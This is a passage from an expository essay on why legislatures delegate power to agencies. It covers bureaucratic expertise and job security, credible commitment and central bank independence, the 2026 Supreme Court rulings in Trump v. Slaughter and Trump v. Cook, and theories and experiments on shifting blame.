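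If four in five successors were zealots, staying would be worth only about 0.007 to him, and even complete job security would not make him learn. He could take the better wage and leave the work to someone else who cared. Gailmard and Patty also find in their model that expertise can disappear if zealots are too common.

The model has two possible outcomes. In a "regime of clerkship", a term from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, nobody learns, everyone leaves after one period and the legislature grants no discretion. In "politicized competence", zealots learn and stay. The legislature may prefer clerkship if policy involves little uncertainty or the officials' preferences are very far from its own.

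Neither outcome is neutral competence, the old ideal of impartial experts who faithfully carry out politicians' choices. The legislature would prefer expert slackers, who have no policy goals of their own. But the reward for becoming an expert is control over policy, which slackers do not value, so the legislature can get expertise only from people who will use it partly for their own ends.

This conclusion depends on ruling out direct payment for expertise. Gailmard and Patty defend that assumption by noting that the US civil service has made little use of financial incentives, and that paying for expertise would not work if legislators could not observe it. They also acknowledge that the conflict would disappear if zealots wanted exactly what the legislature wanted, which would be an extreme case of choosing an ally. They think this is unusual because replacing officials does not remake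 an agency every time the legislature's aims change.

Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) examined how wages and promotion standards affect whether officials gain expertise. In their model, officials cannot make contracts based on performance, and politicians cannot commit by contract not to meddle. Well-designed personnel rules can still encourage motivated officials to learn and stay, but the right rules depend on whether private employers value the expertise.

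### How federal officials gained job security

Gailmard and Patty applied the argument to American history in *Learning While Governing* (2013). Under the patronage system, parties rotated their supporters through federal jobs. An official who expected to leave when his party lost had little reason to master the work. According to a review by Tummers (2014), the book argues that the change to a civil service with limits on dismissal gave officials a reason to develop expertise.

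The change took decades. Gailmard and Patty point out in their earlier article that the Pendleton Act of 1883 created a framework and mildly limited hiring for some posts, but did not itself give officials secure tenure. A series of executive orders did that in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

They also do not claim that politicians introduced the system to produce experts. Other scholars have argued that patronage workers became too hard to monitor as the government grew, or that legislators were responding to public anger about poor administration. The model is better evidence for why job security can be useful than for why politicians adopted it.

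### Does job security produce expertise?

Carpenter links late nineteenth-century personnel reforms to the growth of expert agencies, and in that respect the historical record fits the model. But he also argues that agencies used their growing capacity to win autonomy from politicians. If so, expertise may have led to autonomy as well as the reverse, and finding them together cannot show which came first.

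Alexander and Holloway (2026), in *Fire At Will*, report that studies have found shorter tenures and weaker measured performance among political appointees than among other officials. The theory predicts this, but it is weak evidence that job security made the other officials learn. Appointees may have been less able when they arrived, or may have had harder jobs. A direct test would have to measure what officials learned after their job security changed.

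Alexander and Holloway's own model concerns effort, and its case for protection is more qualified. Officials who support the other party have no reason to work hard if the administration will replace them however well they perform. A rule that requires proof of shirking before dismissal can restore the incentive. The more such officials an administration inherits, the better this rule performs compared with dismissal at will. But officials of the administration's own party work harder under the threat of dismissal after a failed project than under monitoring with the stricter rule. Gailmard and Patty exclude this possibility because their legislature cannot reward or punish an official for first-period results. Their case for secure tenure is therefore probably weakest where results are easy to judge and party loyalty does not decide who stays.

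Experts could also rise without secure tenure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes the Steamboat Inspection Service, which politicians expected an expert to run even while they filled the Post Office with loyalists. Uhler, the expert who became its head, did not know he was a candidate until he received the offer. This case is evidence against the idea that patronage always drives out competence, but it is weaker evidence against Gailmard and Patty's model. Their model is about knowledge that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves government, while an engineer can learn about steamboats in a private job and be paid for that knowledge there.

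Officials may also learn for reasons other than control over policy. Tummers suggests that someone who does not care about a policy may still study it because colleagues expect it. Professional pride could have the same effect on a toxicologist who wants the respect of other toxicologists. If these motives are strong, an agency can have experts who do not demand influence in return, and the legislature need not grant as much discretion as the model implies.

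Agencies can also consult outside scientists, and legislators can hire expert staff. Gailmard models the second option by letting the legislature pay for its own information before it sets the agency's limits, which reduces its need to delegate. But if Aghion and Tirole are right, staff who can redo an agency's analysis also give its officials less reason to do that analysis well, because they make it easier for legislators to overrule the agency.

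## Delegating to make a promise credible

Legislators may delegate a decision to an agency that knows no more than they do, because they do not trust themselves or their successors to keep a promise. They want a credible commitment, an arrangement that makes the promise hard to break even when politicians later want to.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to act, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. In one of their examples, a government that wants no houses on a flood plain announces that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses, the government will want to protect the houses, so people who foresee this will build.

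### Why the public does not believe a sincere promise

Barro and Gordon (1983) applied the idea to inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall and firms hire more. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point above its normal level. The government wants zero inflation, but it also wants output 4 points above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus 0.5 times the square of the gap between output and that target.

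If the government promises zero inflation and keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 0.5 × 4², or 8. But once everyone has agreed wages on that basis, the government can do better by raising inflation to 1.33, which would cut the output gap to 2.67 and the loss to 5.33.

Wage setters can work this out too, so they do not expect zero. If they expect inflation of e, the government's best choice is (e + 4)/3, which is higher than e whenever e is below 2. Expectations therefore settle at 2. Because nobody is surprised, the country gets inflation with output no higher than normal, and the loss is 4 + 8 = 12. The government need not have lied, since its aims never changed.

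### The conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985) proposed giving monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose a central banker shares the government's output target but gives squared inflation a weight of 4, while society gives it a weight of 1. Inflation settles at 2 divided by the policymaker's weight, so it falls from 2 to 0.5. Society's loss falls from 12 to 8.25, close to the 8 it would be if the government could credibly promise zero inflation.

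The remedy makes output less stable when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose that after wages are set, a change in oil prices moves output up or down by 3 points, with equal probability. After a bad shock, the government would let inflation rise from 2 to 3, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker would let inflation rise only from 0.5 to 0.83, and output would fall by 2.67 points.

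| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (weight 1) | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Conservative banker (weight 4) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 11.9 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 3 | 12.5 |

The best weight here is about 3.6. Rogoff showed more generally that society should appoint someone who is more averse to inflation than it is, but who still gives some weight to output.

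This contradicts the ally principle as a rule for choosing agents, because a banker with exactly society's preferences would produce the loss of 15. The legislature delegates here in order to obtain the banker's bias, whereas in the chemical example it accepted the agency's bias to get expertise.

The government can also appoint a banker who weighs inflation as society does but is content with normal output. Average inflation is then zero, policy still responds fully to shocks, and society's loss is 11, lower than any in the table. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that he and his colleagues behaved much like this. Walsh (1995) showed that a contract can achieve the same result by penalising the banker in proportion to inflation. All these remedies require an agent whose incentives differ from the government's.

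### Protecting a bargain from later politicians

Politicians may also worry about what their successors will do. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Moe argued that political uncertainty shapes agencies from the start. Those in power today may lose it, and their successors can redirect the agencies they built. They may therefore protect an agency from political control, including their own. Moe thought these protections helped explain why many agencies are so clumsy. An agency's opponents, whose votes a bill often needs, also have reason to demand structures that hamper it.

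Horn and Shepsle (1989) pointed out that making a promise credible conflicts with controlling bureaucrats. An agency that obeys its political overseers will also obey their successors, while one that can ignore its overseers can pursue its own aims. Shepsle (1992) called the danger from later politicians "coalitional drift".

In the earlier example of a law on a workplace chemical, the enacting coalition agreed on a policy of 4. Suppose there are two periods, and the coalition has probability p of losing power before the second period to opponents who want 8. If politicians can dismiss the agency's head at will, policy is 4 in the first period and changes to 8 in the second if the coalition loses power. If the coalition's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and 4, its expected loss is 16p.

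The coalition could also give the head a fixed term that covers both periods. If the head wants 5, policy is 5 in both periods and the coalition loses 2, so it prefers to insulate the agency whenever its chance of defeat is above one in eight. If the head wants 6, the loss is 8, and the coalition prefers insulation only if its chance of defeat is above one half. If the head wants 7, the loss is 18, and the coalition would rather let its opponents take over the agency than have the head set policy in both periods.

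De Figueiredo (2002) modelled groups that compete for power across many elections, and found that groups that seldom win have the most reason to insulate their policies. A group that expects to govern often would mostly be limiting its own later choices. An insulated agency may therefore be evidence that its founders were electorally weak.

### Agents and trustees

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone concluded that the principal-agent model covers only some delegations. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he distinguished agents, whom politicians appoint to save effort or gain expertise, from trustees, whom they appoint to make a commitment credible. The trustee of an estate holds legal title to the property and must manage it for the beneficiaries, even if the person who set up the trust later changes his mind. Majone thought the European Central Bank was in a similar position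 because it fully controlled monetary policy under a treaty that required it to keep prices stable.

Legislators lose when an agent departs from what they currently want. But a trustee who always did what they currently want could not make their promise credible, so the usual means of control can defeat the purpose of delegating.

Legislators still need some standard for judging a trustee, and the only one available is the purpose in the founding law. This works fairly well for a central bank, because anyone can compare inflation with the target, but less well for an agency told to prevent "unfair" competition, which could claim that almost any decision serves that purpose. An agency may also be a trustee in only some of its work. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates much as a trustee would, but it also supervises banks, for which legislators may mainly want its expertise.

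### Central bank independence and inflation

Central banks offer the best test of the theory because many countries have them, their legal independence varies, and inflation is easy to measure. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand and Spain had some of the least independent central banks, and their inflation averaged around 8 percent.

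Central bank independence showed no clear relation to growth, unemployment or the variability of either. This fits the claim that inflation brings no lasting gain in output, but it is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's prediction that a conservative central banker makes output less stable. Perhaps independent central bankers are more like the ones Blinder describes, who hold ordinary views on inflation and do not want to push output above normal.

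Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term and the limits on lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better guide to inflation. Argentina's governors lasted about a year on average, regardless of their legal term. High turnover is imperfect evidence of political control, however, because governments may also dismiss governors for letting inflation rise.

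Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti (2002) found no link between central banks' legal independence and inflation in the former communist countries early in the transition, when governments were freeing prices. They found a link only once liberalisation had gone far enough.

The main objection to this evidence is that a public that hates inflation may produce both an independent bank and low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that let prices rise, whoever set interest rates. Adam Posen made a related argument about the financial sector, which opposes inflation and can defend a central bank politically. When he measured the strength of that opposition across rich countries, legal independence no longer helped predict inflation.

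Later studies follow countries over time, which removes the influence of national attitudes that do not change. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, with a larger effect in more democratic countries. This is stronger evidence than the early comparisons, but attitudes can change, and a government that has just decided to end high inflation may reform the bank as part of the same programme. Klomp and de Haan (2010) reviewed 59 studies and found that journals had favoured results showing an effect, but some effect remained after they corrected for this.

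Thomas Drechsel estimated the effect of political pressure on the Federal Reserve, using records of US presidents' contacts with Fed officials and what historians know of Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed chair Arthur Burns. He found that political pressure raised prices strongly and persistently without raising output. Because the study covers one country over time, national culture cannot easily explain the result, but the method depends heavily on the Nixon episode.

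Taken together, this makes it likely that independence lowers inflation somewhat, but by less than the early comparisons between rich countries suggested.

### Can a legislature take the power back?

Congress can amend the Federal Reserve Act like any other statute, so a promise that rests on it may not be credible. McCallum (1995) argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to create surprise inflation will be equally tempted to overrule the bank or to leave a contract like Walsh's unenforced.

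The usual reply is that the government loses something by overruling the bank. In the inflation example, it gains 8 − 5.33 = 2.67 by breaking a promise that everyone believes, so the promise is safe if the government would lose more than that by overruling the bank. Legislation is also a poor way to break this promise, because inflation raises output only if it surprises people, and a bill that spends months in Congress gives them time to renegotiate wages. Private pressure on the bank, or the sudden dismissal of its governors, is a greater threat.

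Lohmann (1992) showed that it is best to make overruling a central bank difficult but possible. The government should be able to step in after an extreme shock, when a conservative banker's caution does the most harm. The banker will then often give way first to avoid being overruled.

If the theory is right, delegation should work best where no single politician can undo it. Keefer and Stasavage (2003) found that independent central banks lowered inflation only where several actors with different aims could each block a change in policy. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that central bank reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate constraints on the executive. Rulers under weak constraints could ignore the reform, while countries with strong constraints had less distorted policy to begin with.

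A U.S. president needs Congress to change a statute but can dismiss most agency heads alone. A promise that depends on an agency is therefore weak unless the law also limits the president's power to dismiss its head.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

For ninety years, US law let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss agency heads. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition, it allowed the president to dismiss the five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey over policy. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many more independent agencies, whose heads the law protects from dismissal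 at will or from direct political instruction.

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because they did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against private parties and sues on the government's behalf. In his view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him.

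Slaughter argued that Congress relied on the old rule when it designed these agencies, a legal argument close to the commitment theory. The Supreme Court replied that this reliance was the problem, because Congress had no right to the power it gained. Roberts added that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more subservient to Congress. If he is right, removal protection was never a complete defence against coalitional drift, because it limited a new president's influence but did less against a new majority in Congress, which could still cut the agency's budget.

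Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have delegated so much if it had known presidents would control these agencies. Before 1935, he wrote, a broad grant of authority to a commission risked adding to the president's power, and *Humphrey's Executor* reduced that risk. He cited Landis, who noticed that Congress tended to grant broad powers to independent agencies. The main reason for doubt, which Gorsuch also gave, is that Congress has granted sweeping powers to ordinary executive agencies whose heads never had protection from removal. Such protection may have made some delegations easier to accept, but it cannot explain broad delegation in general.

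He also described delegation as a ratchet, because a simple majority can delegate a power but Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to recover it. A president who benefits from the power will veto any bill to take it back. The veto used to help protect bargains that Congress had placed in independent agencies. It now protects the president's control over the same powers, and policy can change with each president without any amendment to the statute.

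*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The ruling did not settle whether for-cause protections still hold for lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, or for judges on bodies such as the Tax Court.

The same analysis suggests that Congress could take back or redistribute the agencies' powers, or require a supermajority vote before a commission acts. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority members a veto. But a president who can dismiss those members can also leave their seats empty, as the two-member FTC illustrates. If the law then requires more votes than there are members, the commission cannot act, which would protect a promise not to regulate but not a promise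 to enforce a law.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court preserved the rule, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), that the president may dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve, who serve 14-year terms, only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. She denies committing fraud. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before.

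Roberts's opinion for a majority of five rests largely on a commitment argument. He recounts how the Continental Congress, after printing money until its currency was almost worthless, realized that it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. He also quotes Alexander Hamilton, who in 1790 wanted a national bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Kydland and Prescott named this problem time inconsistency nearly two centuries later.

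The majority held that courts can review a dismissal and that a governor must receive notice of the evidence and a chance to respond before being dismissed. It let Cook stay in office because she had received neither. It did not define "cause", but said the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. Otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and a governor who knew this might vote differently. The threat of dismissal could therefore weaken the commitment even if no president carried it out.

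Critics dispute the history. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the early national banks were profit-seeking corporations with no responsibility for monetary policy, and casts doubt on the idea that lawmakers in 1913 set out to create an independent central bank. A Brookings analysis calls Roberts's account superficial. The Treasury secretary sat on the Fed's board until the reforms of 1935. Independence may still help keep inflation low, but that does not show that the Fed's founders intended it.

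*Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter* and suggests that courts may look for similar precedents from the founding era before they allow another. That test has little to do with the strength of the case for commitment. Congress might have an excellent reason to bind itself on a new problem, but a new regulator is unlikely to have an eighteenth-century precedent.

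The Fed's own protection is also set by ordinary law, so Congress could repeal it. Roberts wrote that any change to it "must come from Congress, not the courts" (Axios, *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*, 2026).

Trump has since begun a second attempt to dismiss Cook. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, a 7 October 2026 memorandum created a committee to investigate the allegations and hold a closed hearing in early November. The administration later moved the hearing to 14 December, the date given in Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*.

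On 17 November, Cook's lawyers announced that she would not attend the White House hearing, calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The committee's three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They have reserved the right to hold her absence against her.

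The protection against removal has not yet failed. Cook is still in office, and in September the Fed raised interest rates against the president's wishes, under a chair he had appointed. The strength of the protection now depends on what the courts accept as cause. If a disputed mortgage form from before a governor's appointment is enough, a president who wants lower interest rates will be able to remove governors just by searching their pasts and holding a hearing.

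## Delegating to shift the blame

Legislators may care mainly about re-election, and delegate so that someone else makes the decisions that anger voters. An agency could then be useful to them even if it knew no more than they did. The explanations so far assume instead that legislators delegate because they care what policy results.

### The critics' case

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), Lowi accused Congress of surrendering policymaking. He thought open-ended statutes left policy to bargaining among an agency's officials, the few members of Congress with a stake in its work, and whichever interests had organised. He warned, in a passage McCubbins quotes in *Abdication or Delegation?*, that handing policymaking to the most interested parties "tends strongly to destroy political responsibility".

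Lowi was mostly concerned with who gains influence from delegation, while Schoenbrod (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, is more concerned with why legislators delegate. If they vote for a law that restricts someone, they please some constituents and anger others, and both groups can see from the voting record whom to hold responsible. If they instead order an agency to achieve a popular goal, they get the gratitude at once, and the agency announces the restrictions later. When constituents complain, a legislator can offer to take up their case with the agency. He can even help both sides of the same dispute, because nobody publishes a record of such favours.

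Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. Nearly every legislator could support clean air, since the bill did not limit any particular factory's emissions. By his account, its one real rule required makers of new cars to cut three pollutants by 90 percent, and this was among the few provisions legislators fought over. He thinks such fights matter more to voters than the text of a statute, because local newspapers report how representatives voted.

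Schoenbrod believes delegation can produce too much regulation, because legislators escape blame for its costs, or too little, because they also escape blame for an agency's delays. The Environmental Protection Agency was years late in dealing with leaded petrol, and he is convinced that Congress would have acted sooner if it had been unable to pass the problem on. That claim is hard to test, and because his theory allows for both too much and too little regulation, it is also hard to refute with examples of either.

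According to Epstein and O'Halloran's summary, Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson (1982) saw delegation as a way to deliver private benefits to favoured constituents. A trucking association has good reason to lobby for protection from new competitors, because its own members get the benefit. It has much less reason to lobby for cleaner air, which everyone would enjoy whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. Other groups seldom resist the truckers, because each bears only a small part of the cost. Like Lowi and Schoenbrod, Aranson and his colleagues wanted stricter constitutional limits on delegation.

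### When shifting responsibility pays

In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (1982) asked why legislators so often create an agency instead of writing a rule for courts to enforce. He suspected that the usual answers, such as the complexity of modern problems and legislators' lack of time, were largely rationalisations. One alternative he considered was that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly.

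Suppose, for example, that a clean-air rule would win a legislator 10 units of support from people who want clean air and lose him 8 from people who have to pay for it. If he votes for the rule himself, he gains 2. If he votes to have an agency write it, and keeps 70 percent of the credit but takes only 30 percent of the blame, he gains 7 − 2.4 = 4.6.

If the rule would cost him only 2 units of support, he gains 8 by voting for it directly and 6.4 by delegating it. With these shares, he delegates whenever the cost is above about 4.3. Legislators would therefore write popular and nearly painless measures into the statute, and delegate those that impose visible costs on people likely to complain. They would also pass some programmes that they would reject if they could not delegate. If the cost were 12, the legislator would lose 2 by voting for the rule directly but gain 3.4 by delegating it.

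This argument holds only if blame shifts to the agency more easily than credit does. If the agency took half of each, delegating would shrink the legislator's gain from 2 to 1, and he would delegate only measures that would otherwise lose him votes.

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) suggests why blame might shift more easily than credit. Voters punish a legislator for a cost only if they notice it, connect it to government action, and can see the legislator's part in it. A vote for clean air visibly supports the goal, but a factory owner may not have to pay for new equipment until years later, after an agency has made several decisions of its own, and may never connect the cost to that vote.

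In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so politicians often work harder to avoid blame than to claim credit. He described several ways to avoid blame, including passing a decision to someone else. If he is right, legislators may delegate even a policy that helps more people than it hurts.

### Delegation as a lottery

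Fiorina's survey also included legislators' uncertainty about how regulation will work in practice, which he returned to in *Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power* (1986). This uncertainty makes delegation resemble a lottery among interest groups. When two organised groups want opposite things, legislators afraid of angering either can create an agency where both can hope to win.

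Suppose manufacturers want a policy of 2 and environmental groups want 8. Congress could write a compromise of 5 into law, or create an agency that is equally likely to choose 2 or 8. If each group's loss is the distance between the chosen policy and the one it wants, each loses 3 under the compromise and an average of 3 under the agency. If the loss is the square of that distance, each loses 9 under the compromise and an average of 18 under the agency, so both prefer the compromise. They prefer the agency only if doubling the distance less than doubles the loss. If the loss is the square root of the distance, for example, each group loses 1.73 under the compromise and an average of 1.22 under the agency.

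The lottery's appeal therefore seems to depend on groups liking risk, which is an odd assumption about manufacturers planning long-term investments. Groups could instead be overconfident. With squared losses, a group prefers the lottery if it thinks its chance of winning is above three in four. Both groups may believe this, although their actual chances cannot both be that high.

A statute is also a gamble, because a court will have to interpret it. The objection overlooks this by assuming that a statute would settle the matter. Stephenson modelled a risk-averse legislator who must choose whether an agency or a court will interpret a statute. Vermeule (2006) explains in a reply, *The Delegation Lottery*, that the model assumes agencies tend to be more consistent across issues and courts more consistent over time. The legislator can therefore reduce one kind of risk only by accepting more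 of the other. A cautious legislator may choose an agency for this reason, without finding the gamble itself attractive.

The lottery model predicts that legislators will delegate when well-organised groups of similar strength clash and neither can be sure what the agency will do. When only one side is organised, legislators have no reason to expose it to that uncertainty and can write its benefit into law. The credit-and-blame model predicts that they will delegate even in that case if the organised side would bear the policy's costs, although the other side is too scattered to lobby.

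### Why voters might put up with it

Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and Accountability* (2011) offers a reason why even rational voters might not learn to blame legislators who delegate to avoid blame. Some legislators delegate because an agency knows more than they do, and a voter who sees only the delegation cannot tell which motive a legislator had. If three in four delegations are made for the agency's expertise, a voter who punishes all of them is mostly punishing good judgement.

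The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw denies that voters lose much. He defended broad delegation in *Prodelegation* (1985) and again in a later book, which Schoenbrod quotes at length and answers. Voters choose a representative to deal with issues that nobody can yet foresee, so in Mashaw's view they learn more from a candidate's general outlook than from his vote on one clause of one bill. Specific laws can obscure as much as vague ones. The Clean Air Act, for example, runs to hundreds of pages, many too technical for most citizens to follow. Voters who object to delegation can also vote against legislators who delegate.

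Schoenbrod replies that voters seldom get that choice. Republicans who thought environmental regulation too strict proposed to delegate in ways that would make strict regulation harder, rather than have Congress set the limits itself. He also points to the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gave Congress a fast procedure for repealing new agency rules. Agencies issued thousands of rules in the Act's first eighteen months. The Senate voted on one and the House on none, although legislators had criticised many of them.

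Fear of responsibility is only one explanation for that record. President Clinton's appointees had written most of the rules, and he could have vetoed any repeal. In 2017, when a new president was willing to sign the repeals, Congress used the same procedure to overturn more than a dozen of his predecessor's rules. Legislators will evidently vote on agency rules when the vote can succeed and their party agrees.

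Mashaw's most distinctive argument is that delegation can make government more accountable, because agencies answer to an elected president. If voters choose a president who promised stricter limits on chemicals, a broad statute lets his appointees set them without waiting for Congress, while a detailed statute would keep the policy an earlier Congress chose. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, likewise argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential control makes agencies more accountable and effective. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the argument has also applied to most of the independent commissions.

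Schoenbrod answers that a president runs on many issues at once, including war and the economy, so one agency rule will hardly affect his chances, and he can deny responsibility for a rule he never signed. A member of Congress is more vulnerable. If 5 percent of a district's voters switch to the challenger over a local issue, the incumbent's margin falls by 10 points.

Mashaw is probably right about the few policies that figure in a presidential campaign, and Schoenbrod about the thousands of other rules. The public may not value presidential control for its own sake. *Legitimizing Agencies* (2023), a working draft by a scholar at the Wharton School, found no support for the theory that more presidential involvement makes agencies more legitimate. The responsiveness that Mashaw praises also has a drawback for the coalition that enacted the law, which may regard it as coalitional drift.

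### Closing military bases

The public may gain from delegation even if legislators do it to avoid blame. The best-known example is the closing of surplus military bases, one area where Epstein and O'Halloran think Congress's ordinary process works badly.

Suppose ten districts each have a base that the armed forces no longer need. Closing one base would save each district 1 unit in taxes but cost the base's own district 6 in lost jobs and trade. Each legislator wants to keep his own district's base, and legislators protect one another's, so none closes. Yet if all ten closed, each district would save 10 and lose 6, for a net gain of 4.

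A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the local effects before closing a large base, and over the next decade the Pentagon closed hardly any. Congress then turned to independent commissions. In the rounds from 1991 on, the defense secretary proposed a list of closures based on published criteria, and a commission held hearings and revised it. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

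The first four rounds of base closures shut 97 major bases. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to stop the fifth. A member whose district was losing a base could denounce the closure list and vote against it, knowing it would take effect anyway.

Avoiding blame explains this arrangement well, and so does commitment, since members bound themselves before they knew whose bases would be on the list. Expertise cannot explain it, because the Pentagon had known for years which bases it did not need. The savings were less certain, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out, against an original estimate of $21 billion.

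Schoenbrod need not object to any of this. In *Delegation Running Riot*, a review of his 1993 book, the judge Douglas Ginsburg explains that Schoenbrod defines making law as prescribing a rule of conduct that binds private citizens or state and local governments. Closing one of the government's own bases doesn't prescribe such a rule. Schoenbrod also accepts that legislators protect one another's spending projects, but he thinks a similar pact would collapse for regulation, because the people a rule restricts know it hurts them and complain.

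Trade is a harder case for Schoenbrod, because a tariff does bind private importers. In the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, Congress set tariff rates itself, and legislators traded votes for protection until rates had risen on a huge range of goods. This was the kind of detailed law Schoenbrod asks for, with recorded votes, but the industries largely supplied the rates. In 1934 Congress let the president change rates through agreements with other countries.

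### Experiments on blame

The blame-shifting account assumes that people blame a decision-maker less if he delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), using groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who had the same reason to be selfish. One of the two players who could not choose the split could then pay to reduce the others' earnings.

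When the second player chose the unfair split, he received most of the punishment, rather than the player who had delegated to him. First players delegated much more often when punishment was possible, so avoiding it was evidently one of their motives.

The second player in this experiment could choose the fair outcome, but Grossman and Oexl (2012) found that delegating reduced punishment even when the agent could not. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, pointed out that the players in such games may not regard an unequal split as wrong, in which case taking money from someone need not express blame. He gave participants short accounts of a legislature delegating to an agency and asked them directly how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency than when it produced the same result itself, even if the agency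 could not change that result.

Hill's participants excused the legislature even though the agency had no real choice, which weakens the objection that voters must be fooled. Legislators may therefore be able to avoid blame without giving an agency any discretion. But each participant judged a made-up case. In a real election, a challenger has good reason to remind voters who gave the agency its task.

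### Do painful or popular issues lead to more delegation?

If legislators delegate to avoid blame, they should do it most on contentious issues that voters follow. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, compared 247 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992, using Epstein and O'Halloran's count of the provisions in each law that delegate authority. He measured public attention by how often Gallup respondents named an issue as the most important problem facing the country.

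The pattern was the reverse. In laws on issues that usually attracted little attention, an average of 36 percent of provisions delegated authority, compared with 25 percent for issues that attracted more. The share was 54 percent in laws on foreign trade, 12 percent in laws on social welfare and only 7 percent in laws on the economy as a whole.

Lavertu speculates that organised groups prefer vague laws when they expect the public to lose interest, because they can then fight over the details at an agency with few people watching. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. One financial lobbyist said the law had settled no more than a quarter of the details, and a lobbyist for consumers worried that public anger would no longer help her side once regulators took over. His explanation is closer to Lowi's account than to Schoenbrod's.

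Blame avoidance may still matter in some cases. On issues that usually attract attention, laws delegated more authority when public concern had been high in the years before they passed, mainly if the House vote was close. Environmental laws, Schoenbrod's chief example, delegated authority in 47 percent of their provisions, a higher share than laws on any other issue except trade.

These comparisons cannot rule out expertise as the reason for delegating. Energy and space policy get little public attention, but legislators may delegate them only because they are technical. The count also gives a trivial provision the same weight as one that decides who pays, though a legislator trying to avoid blame would care mostly about the provision that decides who pays.

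If legislators delegate for expertise, we should expect them to hand over technical questions even when no voter would mind the answer, and to decide simple ones themselves even when voters will dislike the answer. If they delegate to avoid blame, we should expect the opposite. Schoenbrod notes that members of Congress have used delegation to avoid blame for raising their own salaries, a decision that needs no special knowledge.

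Stronger evidence would come from a change that made votes easier to trace without making policy more technical. In 1971 the House began to record how each member voted on many amendments that members had previously decided anonymously. If legislators delegate to avoid blame, House bills should then have begun to delegate more of the decisions about who pays, while delegating decisions that hurt nobody as often as before. If legislators delegate to use agencies' expertise, there is no reason to expect that difference.

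## Can procedures set in advance keep an agency on course?

Legislators who delegate only to escape blame may not care much what the agency then does. In 1987 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators who want a particular policy pursue it largely through administrative procedure. On this view, rules about whom an agency must consult, what it must prove and who may sue it serve partly to steer its decisions. These rules can work without legislators watching the agency or even knowing what it is deciding.

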